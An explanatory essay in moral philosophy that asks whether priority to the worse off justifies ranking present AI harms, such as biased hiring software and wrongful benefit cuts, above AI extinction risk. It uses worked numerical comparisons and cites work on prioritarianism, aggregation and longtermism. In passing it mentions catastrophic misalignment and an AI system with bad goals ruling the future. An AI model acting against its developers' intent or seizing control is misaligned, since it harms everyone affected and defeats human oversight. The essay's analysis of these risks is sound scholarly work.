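# Justice, priority to the worse off, and the ranking of present AI harms above extinction risk

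## The ranking in dispute and the ideas needed to judge it

Worries about artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad groups. Present AI harm is harm that AI systems, or the people who build and use them, already cause. Examples include hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants, police who arrest the wrong person after a false face match, and companies that exploit the workers behind their products. Extinction risk is the probability that AI leads to the death of all humans. Many people take both seriously but disagree about which should come first when money, legislative time and research effort are limited. A sizeable group of academics and journalists thinks present harm should. The public seems to lean the same way, judging by a University of Zurich study of over 10,000 British and American respondents, described in SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday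 Predictions, Study Finds* (2025).

The case for this ranking rests partly on facts, since people who think AI will not kill everyone have little reason to spend much on preventing extinction. It also rests partly on values, and that part, if sound, might hold even on a fairly high estimate of the risk. The two parts are hard to separate because the best-known defenders of the ranking draw on both.

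### A ranking with a condition attached

The most careful version of this ranking comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They list large, diffuse risks, including entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, growing inequality, a declining free press, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They argue that if AI is normal technology, these risks are "far more important" than the catastrophic ones, because they arise from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, with AI amplifying instabilities that society already has. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, with its rapid urbanisation and harsh working conditions.

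Some of the harms on that list have begun and others are forecasts, so the ranking puts ordinary social damage, both current and expected, above catastrophe. More importantly, the ranking depends on AI being "normal", meaning comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but slow. On this view, developers have to turn new methods into products, and users then have to reorganise their work around those products. Each step takes time, so the large effects take decades. People stay in control throughout, partly because a system that took commands in a dangerously literal way would fail in some minor job long before anyone trusted it with a major one.

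Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against the intent of its developer or user with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could settle it. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the question. The comparison supports their ranking less than it may seem to, because a speculative risk in this sense need not be small, and a 2% chance was ample reason to keep observing YR4.

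The forecast also does not settle the ranking. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their scenario as the median outcome and admit that they cannot be certain of it. A reader who finds that scenario the most likely but gives uncontrollable AI a one-in-ten chance must still decide how much that chance should count, and knowing the median does not help. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the usual method, multiplying the badness of an outcome by its probability, does not work for AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past cases, and poker players can compute odds from the rules. AI risk has neither a reference class of similar events nor a precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the badness of extinction depends on moral values, since some people count all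 the future lives it would rule out.

So their ranking comes from how they expect the world to be, together with a refusal to calculate with small probabilities that it will be different. They leave open whether values also play a part, since their closing list of what makes up a worldview (assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and so on) ends with "(possibly) values".

They have since restated the thesis and kept the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argued that benefits and risks arise from deploying AI systems, not from developing them, and that effort should therefore go mostly into deployment, even if AI systems start to improve themselves. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan counted existential threats among "valid things to worry about" and welcomed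 research on them, while still expecting the effects of AI to take decades. The pair's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, deals with cyber and biological risks. It describes the downsides of extraordinary government measures and argues for resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Their position depends on predictions about how quickly AI will affect society and whether people can control it, not on indifference to catastrophe. A reader who rejects those predictions has no reason yet to accept the ranking.

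### The extinction statement and its critics

Narayanan had defended a similar order of priorities two years before the normal-technology essay. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that many academics and technology executives had signed. It called for the world to treat extinction risk from AI as "a global priority" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. A reply appeared the same day from Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*

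They accepted that recent progress may have raised the probability of a rogue system wiping out humanity. But they argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and they doubted that most signatories thought the danger was close. In their view, any industry leaders who did think so should have shut down their data centres immediately. Existing systems, they said, were "already causing much more concentrated harm" and were sure to worsen inequality, and these problems could be remedied now, without an unpredictable scientific advance. The three also warned that a society that neglects its existing AI problems gives no reason for confidence that it will manage later ones, and that the rules industry leaders wanted against rogue AI would strengthen those leaders' control of the technology.

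Some of the statement's supporters were uneasy about ranking extinction risk above present harms. In The Boston Globe's *AI's future worries us. So does AI's present* (2023), research fellows at the Center for AI Safety criticised a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Hinton had told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired as co-leader of its Ethical AI team, were not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan, who had helped to write the statement and gather signatures for it, went further and called the choice a false dichotomy. They argued that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and that competition pushes companies to release systems without enough checks. Both problems contribute to present harms and could contribute to an eventual catastrophe.

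That is a good argument for measures such as independent audits, which would help with both present harms and extinction risk. It is less useful to a funder deciding whether to give the next million to victims of a faulty welfare system or to research on controlling advanced AI. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and when they do, someone has to rank them.

The argument returned in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance above 10% within ten years. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quoted both men and argued that speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its human masters, for example in war. FOX 13 Seattle's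 *UW professor says real risk of artificial intelligence may already be here* quoted Chirag Shah, who studies AI at the University of Washington. He called extinction "a very far-fetched scenario" and worried more about poorly tested systems that already help to screen job and college applicants. A low enough probability of extinction would support Shah's ranking, as he states it, without any unusual moral premise.

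### Facts, strategy and values

These writers give different kinds of reasons, often within one paragraph. Some are factual and concern how likely extinction is, how soon it might come, and what anyone can do about it now. Others are strategic and start from the scarcity of attention. They include the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, and the hope that institutions that learn to govern today's systems will be readier for later ones. Strategic reasons are factual too, since they predict what will happen if people stress one problem over the other, but someone could accept them and still think the risk of extinction is quite high.

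Values are the remaining sort, and they are easy to miss. When Lazar and colleagues complained of "concentrated" harm, they may have meant only that it is easy to see. They may also have meant that a heavy loss to a few people is morally worse than the same total loss spread thinly across many. The second claim is about what matters, so forecasts can't confirm or refute it.

Three years before the extinction statement, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) tried to separate fact from value in this dispute. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, they criticised the habit of sorting AI research into "near-term" and "long-term" because they thought these labels bundle four questions together: how advanced the AI systems are, how far ahead the effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme. Some of the disagreements they found are empirical and concern the pace of AI progress, the severity of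 each problem and the chance of doing useful work on it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng was making a point of the last kind when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Other disagreements are normative and concern whether people have a special obligation to those alive today over those who will live later, and whether the worst off should come first. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that somebody who puts the worst off first will probably choose to work on AI and social justice, whatever they think about the trade-off between certain effects and extreme ones.

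In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe two camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment", though they say both are stereotypes that many researchers do not fit. They suggest that one root difference is arguably how likely each camp thinks uncontrollable AI is, but that the camps also differ in values, independently of that estimate. On their account, the Alignment agenda reflects mainly utilitarian values, which here means protecting the interests of the greatest number, including future generations. The Ethics agenda reflects "prioritarian or egalitarian values". A prioritarian thinks that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, and an egalitarian objects to inequality between people as such.

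Bristow and colleagues infer that diagnosis from research agendas, which are poor evidence of values, so it is unclear how far to trust it.

A utilitarian who thought extinction from AI impossible would also work on biased software. A prioritarian who thought it probable might drop everything else to prevent it, since the death of everyone includes the death of the worst off. What does seem right is that two people could agree on every probability and still rank the two problems differently. Five moral grounds might lead one of them to put present harm first:

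- A benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, and the victims of present AI harm are often badly off already.
- Very small claims should not add up to outweigh a large one, and a slight cut in extinction risk gives each person only a very small claim.
- Identified victims, whom others know in advance to be the ones harmed, have a stronger call on help than statistical victims, the unknown members of a group in which some will be harmed.
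- People who may never exist have no claim to come into existence, so the future lives that extinction would prevent should not swell the case against it.
- Those who wrong others must stop and repair the damage, and they may not put this off because the money would do more good elsewhere.

A person can hold all five and still think extinction a terrible thing.

### Expected value, claims, and before and after

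Those who put extinction risk first usually reason from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a shopkeeper with a leaking roof might face a 5% chance that a storm this winter will ruin stock worth £8,000. A repair that removes the danger costs £300. The expected loss is 5% of £8,000, or £400, so the repair is worth the money even though the storm probably won't come. The same reasoning can favour spending to prevent an AI catastrophe that will probably never happen.

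Expected value is a total, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses. We can keep track of individuals by considering their claims. A claim is a person's reason to want one option chosen, and the more that person stands to gain or lose, the stronger the claim. Suppose the last bus of the night can wait four minutes for a nurse who will otherwise sleep in the station. The nurse has a strong claim that the bus should wait, while each of the thirty passengers on board has a weak claim that it should leave. Adding up the passengers' claims and weighing the sum against the nurse's claim is called aggregation, and many people feel that the sum is irrelevant in a case like this.

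Risk complicates claims because we can measure them by people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by the outcomes that may result (ex post). Suppose a village of 2,000 can save every resident £20 by no longer gritting its footpath in winter. Everyone knows that exactly one resident will then slip and break a hip, but nobody can tell who. Ex ante, everyone gets £20 in return for a 1 in 2,000 chance of a broken hip, and quite possibly everyone would accept. Ex post, one person has a broken hip so that 1,999 others can have £20 each. The largest complaint against the plan is therefore tiny ex ante but serious ex post, even though the facts are the same.

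### The two-programme example

Suppose a public fund can pay for only one of two proposals. The common measure for both is lifetime well-being, a single number for how well a person's whole life goes.

Programme A tackles present harm, perhaps by replacing software that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. It spares 1,000 badly off people a loss of 10 units each that would otherwise be certain, so they end at 40 instead of 30. Programme B tackles extinction risk. It cuts by one in a million the chance that all 8 billion living people die soon. If they did, each would end at 35 instead of 70.

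| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| People who may benefit | 1,000 | 8 billion |
| Gain to each if the programme makes the difference | 10 units | 35 units |
| Probability that it makes the difference | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected gain per person | 10 units | 0.000035 units |
| Total expected gain | 10,000 units | 280,000 units |

On expected value, B leads by 28 to 1. The two programmes would tie if B cut the risk by about 1 in 28 million, which is roughly 10,000 divided by the product of 8 billion and 35. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure a life to the nearest unit, and one in a million is a round figure, not an estimate of what any real budget would achieve. The example also leaves out future generations, and counting them would increase B's lead enormously.

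The choice between ex ante and ex post makes a large difference. If a unit were worth a year of good life, Programme A would give each of its beneficiaries ten years, while Programme B would give each person on Earth an expected gain of about eighteen minutes. Ex ante, nobody's claim to B comes close to the claims to A. Ex post, B changes nothing in 999,999 cases out of a million, but in the remaining one it saves 8 billion people from losing 35 units each, a larger loss than any that A prevents.

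In this example, the facts alone could favour A. If B cut the risk by only one in a billion, its expected gain would fall to 280 units and A's would be about 36 times as large, without any special moral premise. A programme can't cut a risk by more than the whole risk, so anyone who puts the entire extinction risk below 1 in 28 million should choose A. But people who call a risk "far-fetched" don't usually mean odds that long. A more promising factual argument for A is that the budget would barely reduce the risk, which even someone who shared Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could believe. If the cut is still one in a million, a defender of A needs a moral reason either to weigh the gains of A's beneficiaries at least 28 times as heavily or not to choose by adding up gains.

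## Extra weight for the worse off

The most natural reason to give so much extra weight to the gains of Programme A's beneficiaries is that they are badly off. Software that wrongly stops welfare payments hurts people who had little to begin with, and ten units seem to matter more when they go to someone who would otherwise end life at 30 than to someone who would end it at 60. Prioritarianism is the theory that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Whether it can justify a factor of 28 depends on how steeply the extra weight rises and on who counts as worse off, which is not obvious when the rival programme prevents an early death for everybody.

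### Priority and equality

In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the idea the form that philosophers still discuss. He began with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent of two children can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the other child could get special treatment for a painful handicap. Parfit put the children's well-being at 25 and 9 in the suburb, and at 20 and 10 in the city, with the healthy child's figure first. Utilitarians choose the suburb because its total is higher, at 34 rather than 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the handicapped child, even though that child would gain less from the city than the healthy child would from the suburb.

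Nagel called this an egalitarian judgement, but Parfit saw that it could rest on either of two ideas. An egalitarian can favour moving to the city because it narrows the gap between the children. On the Priority View, Parfit's name for prioritarianism, the gap is irrelevant. Parfit compared this to how people high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody stood lower down. Likewise, a prioritarian helps the handicapped child because that child is badly off, and would have the same reason to help if the healthy sibling did not exist.

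The difference shows when equality comes from making some people worse off. Suppose a disaster reduces the better off to everyone else's level and helps nobody. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say the disaster was good in one way, because it removed the inequality. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. Most egalitarians also care about how much well-being there is, so they can say that the disaster made things worse overall. Parfit (2012) replied that this isn't enough, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, accepts that levelling down is good in one way, and rejects the objection's premise that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone.

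Extinction is an extreme case of the problem. It would prevent all later inequality, and an egalitarian of this kind has to count that in its favour, however slightly. A prioritarian sees nothing good in extinction, so prioritarianism better suits people who want to put present AI harm first without calling extinction good in any respect.

### How strong the priority is

Prioritarians score an outcome by applying a function *g* to each person's lifetime well-being *w* and adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) adopts a definition in which *g* always rises, but ever more slowly as *w* increases. A benefit to anyone therefore makes the outcome better, and the slowing means that moving a unit of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, is also an improvement. Utilitarians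 add up *w* itself, so they are indifferent to the transfer.

The sum also leaves unaffected people out of the comparison. How well off the ancient Egyptians were makes no difference to which of two programmes a fund should choose today. It can matter, however, under a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and weights them by rank.

All this leaves the shape of *g* open. A convenient family of functions goes back to the British economist Anthony Atkinson and has one adjustable number, gamma:

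*g(w) = w^(1 − gamma) / (1 − gamma)*, or the natural logarithm of *w* when gamma is 1.

When gamma is 0, this is utilitarianism. At higher values, the weight on a small gain is inversely proportional to *w* raised to the power gamma. A small gain to someone at half your level therefore counts twice as much as the same gain to you at gamma 1, four times as much at gamma 2 and 32 times as much at gamma 5.

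Philosophers mostly defend the family and not a particular number. Parfit said that his view does not tell us how much priority to give and that "we must simply use our judgement". Still, the examples in the literature give some idea of what people have in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates several arguments with the square root, which is equivalent to gamma 0.5. That is too weak to vindicate Nagel: on Parfit's numbers, the parent should move to the city only if gamma is at least about 1.9. (Parfit warned that such figures suggest a precision that doesn't exist, so this is a rough guide.)

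Leximin, the most extreme view, always puts the worst-off person's interests first, however much others lose. Atkinson's family approaches it as gamma grows without limit. The encyclopedia's example is a pill that can either cure many people of a serious chronic illness or stop one man's headaches from getting slightly worse. The man also has the illness, so his headaches make him a little worse off than the others, and leximin gives him the pill. Few people would accept that. A gamma of 5 is much less extreme but still demanding, since one unit for a person at 35 outweighs one unit each for 31 people at 70. Someone who shares Nagel's intuition has reason to raise gamma to about 2. Raising it much above 5 requires an argument beyond intuitions of that kind.

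### The two programmes judged by their outcomes

Ex post prioritarianism sums *g(w)* for each possible outcome and then takes the expected value. At gamma 2, *g(w)* is −1/*w*. Programme A's score is 1,000 × (1/30 − 1/40), or about 8.3. Programme B's is 8 billion × one in a million × (1/35 − 1/70), or about 114. B still leads by about 14 to 1.

The table gives the same ratio for other strengths of priority. The last column is for a case in which A's beneficiaries are much worse off and the programme raises them from 10 to 20 instead of from 30 to 40.

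| Gamma | B's lead if A raises people from 30 to 40 | B's lead if A raises people from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 2 | 14 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 6 to 1 | 0.05 to 1 |

For the original beneficiaries, priority makes surprisingly little difference. Gamma would have to reach almost 15 before A tied, and at that strength a person at half your level gets more than 20,000 times your weight.

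An early death is itself a way of being badly off. Parfit lists shorter lives, along with poverty and ill health, among the ways people can be worse off. Someone who would have had 70 units over a lifetime but dies with 35 has done little better than A's beneficiaries do without help, and worse than they do with it. Prioritarians therefore give extra weight to both groups. At gamma 2, a unit for A's beneficiaries counts only about twice as much as a unit for the people B might save, so B's lead halves.

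If A instead reaches people at 10, a unit to them counts about twelve times as much at gamma 2, and A ranks above B once gamma passes about 2.7. Someone moved by Nagel's case could accept a gamma that high. So it matters a great deal whether the victims of present AI harm are merely poorer than average or have among the worst lives anyone lives. A wrongful arrest or a rejected job application may do great damage to someone whose life as a whole is near the average. Workers who spend years reviewing violent material for very low pay may be closer to the lower group.

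But the figure of 35 is an average, and the victims of a real extinction would include small children who had barely lived. If a quarter of the 8 billion were children who would die at 10, and everyone else would die at about 43, the average would still be 35 and B's utilitarian lead would still be 28 to 1. But B's lead over the original Programme A would rise from 14 to about 27 at gamma 2, and from 6 to about 240 at gamma 5. Against the programme for people at 10, B would now lead by 4.5 to 1 at gamma 2 and by about 2 to 1 at gamma 5, and it would stay ahead however high gamma goes.

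This is awkward for anyone who puts present harms first because of priority to the worse off. The stronger the priority, the more the total depends on whoever would end up worst off, and it is hard to be worse off over a whole life than a child who dies at five. A could still rank higher if its beneficiaries' lives were barely worth living, but that would justify putting only a few kinds of present harm first.

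Making the priority absolute doesn't help much either. Sufficientists hold that people below some threshold of well-being come before everyone above it, however many people are in each group. If the threshold is 45, both A's beneficiaries and the average victim of extinction fall below it, and B still ranks higher because there are so many more extinction victims. A ranks higher only if the threshold is low enough to exclude, or nearly exclude, people who die with 35, and even then the children would remain below it.

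### Worse off over a lifetime or worse off now

These results depend on measuring how well off people are over their whole lives. Nagel and John Rawls, the American theorist of justice, both thought of priority that way. Parfit noted that we might instead favour those who are worse off at the time, or those whose needs are most urgent. He tested the idea of favouring urgent needs by asking whether to treat a painful illness of the rich or pay for seaside holidays for the poor, supposing that everyone involved would prefer a holiday to the small relief from treatment. If the treatment should still come first, urgency matters more than overall disadvantage. Parfit thought this view defensible but set it aside, and he assumed that the people in his examples who were worse off at the time were also worse off over their lives.

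In the two-programme example, who counts as worse off depends on whether well-being is measured over a whole life or at present. Most of the people whom an extinction would kill are doing tolerably well today, unlike a person whose payments have just stopped. If the fund weights each gain by how well off the recipient is now, the victims of extinction no longer get extra weight for dying early.

If A's beneficiaries now live at a third of everyone else's level, a unit of benefit to them counts three times as much at gamma 1, nine times at gamma 2 and 27 times at gamma 3. B's lead falls to about 3 to 1 at gamma 2 and almost disappears at gamma 3, and by gamma 5 A is ahead by nearly 9 to 1. These figures keep each person's weight fixed at the present level, without adjusting it as they gain. The momentary reading therefore strengthens the case for prioritising present harm far more than the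 lifetime reading does, and it fits how campaigners talk about people in need.

The momentary view is also harder to defend. A fund choosing in July between two winter shelters would be wrong to ignore people who are comfortable now but will be homeless in December. It should consider how people will be doing when the help arrives, rather than when it makes the decision. If an AI catastrophe came, its victims would at that moment be about as badly off as anyone can be. One objection is that Programme B's main benefit comes afterwards, in years of ordinary life that deserve no special weight. But then we have to compare those years with being dead, and it isn't clear that a dead person has any level of well-being in 2050. The momentary view draws most of its appeal from cases in which everyone stays alive, so it is a weak guide here.

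### Weighing prospects instead of outcomes

Ex ante prioritarianism uses the same measure of well-being but gives a different answer. It applies *g* to each person's expected lifetime well-being and then adds up the results. Hardly anybody's expected level is near 35. If extinction is unlikely, the typical person has an expected level of almost 70, and Programme B raises it by 0.000035 units. The view therefore counts B as a tiny benefit to each of 8 billion fairly well-off people.

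Against the original Programme A, B's lead falls to about 14 at gamma 1 and 7 at gamma 2. At gamma 5, A wins by about 1.3 to 1. If A's beneficiaries start from 10, A needs a gamma only slightly above 2 to win. Including children makes little difference now, because a child with a one-in-a-million chance of dying early has excellent prospects.

So a prioritarian who wants to put present harm first should judge by prospects, though there are good reasons both for and against doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people, Carlie and Dave. Either a coin toss decides which of them gets 80 and which gets 20, or both get 50 for certain. Each expects 50 either way, so the ex ante view, which judges by prospects, ranks the options as equal. But however the coin lands, one of them ends up badly off, and prioritarians think this outcome is worse than 50 each. Since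 they know before the toss that they will prefer the equal outcome afterwards, indifference beforehand is hard to justify.

The ex post view, which judges by outcomes, avoids that result. But it still chooses the safe option if that option gives Carlie and Dave slightly less than 50 each, even though the gamble would give both of them better prospects. No prioritarian ranking can both respect what is better for each person in prospect and always prefer the option that is better however things turn out. Utilitarianism can do both, but it gives no extra weight to the worse off.

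Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve have turned the problem into a well-known objection. In the encyclopedia's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and she needs treatment before anyone knows which. Treatment aimed at the severe impairment would leave her well-being at 4 if her impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. Treatment aimed at the slight impairment would leave it at 2 or 10, respectively. Her expected well-being is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second. With a square-root function, though, the ex post scores are 2.323 and 2.288, so the ex post prioritarian chooses the first treatment, which is worse for Anandi in expectation. Otsuka and Voorhoeve ask what could justify that choice when nobody else is involved.

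Otsuka and Voorhoeve contrast Anandi with Bernard, who will certainly have the severe impairment, and Chimwala, who will certainly have the slight one. A treatment could raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. Here we may well favour Bernard, because he is the worse off of two people who both want help. Ex post prioritarians weigh the two cases in the same way. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this ignores the separateness of persons, since Anandi can trade a worse result in one possible future against a better one in another, whereas Bernard does not benefit from Chimwala's good fortune.

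The objection applies directly to extinction risk. Programme B would spare every person a small chance of a short life, and at gamma 2 that benefit counts for twice as much under the ex post view as under the ex ante view (14 to 1 against 7 to 1). The difference arises entirely because the ex post view gives each person's possible bad future more weight than it has in their own expected well-being. If Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right, that extra weight has no justification. Extinction would harm almost everybody together, so the fund doesn't need the extra weight to settle competing claims among the people whom B protects.

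Prioritarians have several replies. Some, including Andrew Williams, treat priority as a principle for resolving conflicts between people, so it doesn't apply to Anandi's case. This answers the objection but doesn't clearly remove the extra weight on B, because choosing between A and B is a conflict between people. Parfit proposed a hybrid view that considers both prospects and outcomes. Nils Holtug finds the original verdict acceptable because, if a child might have a good future or a bad one, it seems more urgent to benefit the child in the bad future, even with no other person to consider. Prioritarians can also answer the charge that they ignore competing claims by saying that Bernard has the stronger claim, because his gain starts from a lower level.

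One could also question the objection's assumption that a gamble is exactly as good for Anandi as its expected well-being. Perhaps a chance of losing two units is worse for a person than an equal chance of gaining two is good. If so, and if the curve describing this caution is the same as *g*, the ex post choice is also the best one for her, and the conflict disappears. Everybody would then have a self-interested reason to weigh an early death heavily, and B would keep the extra credit it gets ex post. But whether well-being should be measured this way is contested, so it seems a weak basis for choosing between two programmes.

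Another approach scores each outcome by the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution, and then takes the expected value of that score. Priority affects the result only where people in the same outcome fare differently. In the simplest version of the example, extinction puts everyone at the same level, so this rule gives almost the same figures as the ex ante approach, about 7 to 1 at gamma 2 and a narrow win for A at gamma 5. Its drawback is that the fund has to know how well off unaffected people are, including people long dead.

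If we measure over whole lives, giving priority to the worse off favours the original Programme A most when we use the ex ante ratios. Even then, B stays ahead until gamma reaches about 4.7, where a person at half your level counts about 26 times as much as you do.

### People not yet born

The discussion so far covers only living people. Extinction would also prevent all future people from existing, and extending priority to them raises a technical problem with large consequences.

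Total prioritarianism adds up *g(w)* for everyone who ever lives. If the same people exist in every outcome, adding a constant to *g* doesn't change how outcomes rank. If the number of people varies, the constant can change the ranking, because it is added once for each person. When gamma is 2, *g(w)* is −1/*w*, which is negative for every happy life, so each birth would make the world worse and extinction would be an improvement. To avoid this, *g* has to be zero at the level where a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Atkinson's function does this when gamma is below 1. When gamma is 1 or more, the function falls without limit as well-being approaches zero, so adding a constant can't make it zero there.

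One remedy is to choose a critical level above zero and to count each life as *g(w)* minus the value of *g* at that level. A new life then improves the outcome if it is above the level and worsens it if it is below. But under strong priority, the value of future lives depends heavily on the critical level, and nobody knows how to set it. At gamma 2, a new life at 70 adds over eleven times as much if the critical level is 1 as it does if the level is 10. At gamma 5, it adds about 10,000 times as much.

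Even a choice fairly unfavourable to B leaves A far behind. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argued in *The case for strong longtermism* that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. In the most modest scenario they tabulate, humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species, and 100 trillion people are still to live. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million then preserves 100 million lives in expectation. With future lives at 70 and a critical level of 10, B leads even the programme for people at 10 by more than 100,000 to 1, whatever gamma is. Ranking A above B therefore requires denying that future lives count like this, which is a different moral ground from priority to the worse off.

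Prioritarians can deny this. Parfit came to think that his view could not apply where different people would exist in different outcomes, and that such cases need other principles. Others use average prioritarianism, which divides the total by the number of people, so adding lives does not in itself make an outcome better. Jacob Nebel, in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People* (2017), sketched a "person-affecting prioritarianism" for uncertain choices about who will exist. These approaches all leave open whether people who may never exist have claims at all.

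Like total utilitarianism, total prioritarianism has the odd result that a vast population with lives barely worth living ranks above a smaller one with excellent lives. Under total prioritarianism, this can happen even when the vast population has less total well-being, because well-being counts for more at low levels. If the long future would contain many wretched lives as well as good ones, priority also lowers the value of keeping it going, because a life below zero takes away more value than a life equally far above zero adds.

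People often suggest that priority to the worse off favours the present because future generations will be richer than we are. That is right when the choice is about improving the lives of people who will exist anyway. At gamma 2, raising somebody from 140 to 150 counts for less than a seventeenth as much as raising somebody from 30 to 40. Stefansson (2021), in *Should welfare equality be a global priority?*, posed a sharper case, in which one generation can accept a slight loss to give an enormous gain to a later one that would otherwise be equally well off. If both generations start at 50 and are the same size, then at gamma 5 a loss of 8 units for each person in the earlier generation outweighs any gain to the later one, however large.

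Extinction is different because it takes away whole lives, not just some of the comfort of people who are well off. At gamma 2 with a critical level of 10, a future life at 140 adds only about 8% more value than a future life at 70. The wealth of future people is therefore a reason not to sacrifice much to make them wealthier, but it isn't a reason to care less about whether they exist.

### Whether priority strengthens the longtermist case

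Greaves and MacAskill briefly argue that risk aversion seems to strengthen their case, because the programmes they favour reduce the chance of catastrophe. They add that similar remarks apply, with minor modifications, to ex post prioritarianism. They do not quantify either point.

The analogy is looser than it sounds. Someone averse to risk, in the sense they use, gives extra weight to outcomes in which total well-being is low, and extinction is plainly one of those. Prioritarians give extra weight to individuals whose own well-being is low. Extinction leaves the living with shortened lives, but the people who never come to exist are not badly off in it, because they are not there. Priority also raises the value of the rival programme whenever that programme helps the poor. (Even the claim about risk aversion is open to question: the guide to longtermism at PhilPapers lists work by Lara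 Buchak and Richard Pettigrew on whether the view holds for the risk-averse.)

In the two-programme example, ex post priority strengthens the case for B only if A helps people who are already doing well. If A raised its beneficiaries from 60 to 70, B's lead at gamma 2 would grow from 28 to 48. With the original Programme A, B's lead shrinks from 28 to 14, or stays close to 28 if the victims of extinction include many children.

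Greaves and MacAskill use a harder benchmark, mosquito nets against malaria, which they take to be the best way to help people in the near future. Nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they cautiously assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of work would reduce that risk by 1% of its size. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 0.008 lives per $100. If only living people count, nets save about three times as many lives per dollar, even before giving extra weight to the worse off. Malaria kills mainly young children, so that weight widens the gap.

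A higher estimate of the risk reverses this. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% and the same money still averted 1% of that risk, $100 would save 0.8 living people in expectation, 32 times as many as it would if spent on nets. Few plausible changes in gamma would change the result as much as this change in the risk estimate.

With future people included, Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate is that $100 of AI work does as much good as saving 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as spending it on nets. If each child saved by a net has a lifetime wellbeing of 70 instead of 5, each future life also reaches 70, and the critical level is 10, that advantage falls to about 1,800 times at gamma 2 and about 250 times at gamma 5. If the critical level is 1 instead, the advantage at gamma 2 rises to more than 20,000 times. Their case survives giving priority to the worse off, as they claimed,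 but whether that priority strengthens or weakens it depends on the critical level.

They also argue that work on AI could improve a long future that will happen anyway, for example by preventing a system with bad goals from ruling it. Giving priority to the worse off has clearer implications here. Preventing vast numbers of people from living in misery deserves extra weight. If the work would instead make people magnificently well off rather than merely comfortable, it deserves much less, and a prioritarian could reasonably spend the money on people who are at 10 today.

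## Whether many small claims can outweigh one large claim

Prioritarians give extra weight to gains for the worse off, but they still add gains up, so tiny gains to enough people will outweigh large gains to a few. A defender of Programme A might object to adding the gains up. Each of A's 1,000 beneficiaries stands to gain 10 units, while nobody's expected gain from Programme B exceeds 0.000035 units. Perhaps claims that small shouldn't count against claims that large, however many people have the small ones.

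Seth Lazar and colleagues may have had limits to aggregation in mind when they complained of "concentrated" harm, since Lazar, a philosopher, has also published on those limits under risk.

### The case against adding up

John Taurek took the most radical position in a 1977 paper, *Should the Numbers Count?* In his example, six people will die without a drug. Five of them each need a fifth of the supply, and the sixth, David, needs all of it. Most people would save the five, which is better for each of them and worse for David. But Taurek argued that nobody undergoes five deaths, so there is no one from whose point of view five deaths are worse than one. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, compares this to Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons by treating different people's gains and losses as if one person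 had them all.

Many who agree with Taurek would hold a lottery. Moreno favours the version defended by Weyma Lübbe, which gives David and the five each a 50% chance, because that is the highest equal chance they can all have. Some real institutions do something similar. Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs in several European countries, does not give patients who need two organs lower priority than those who need one, although the same two organs could save two people.

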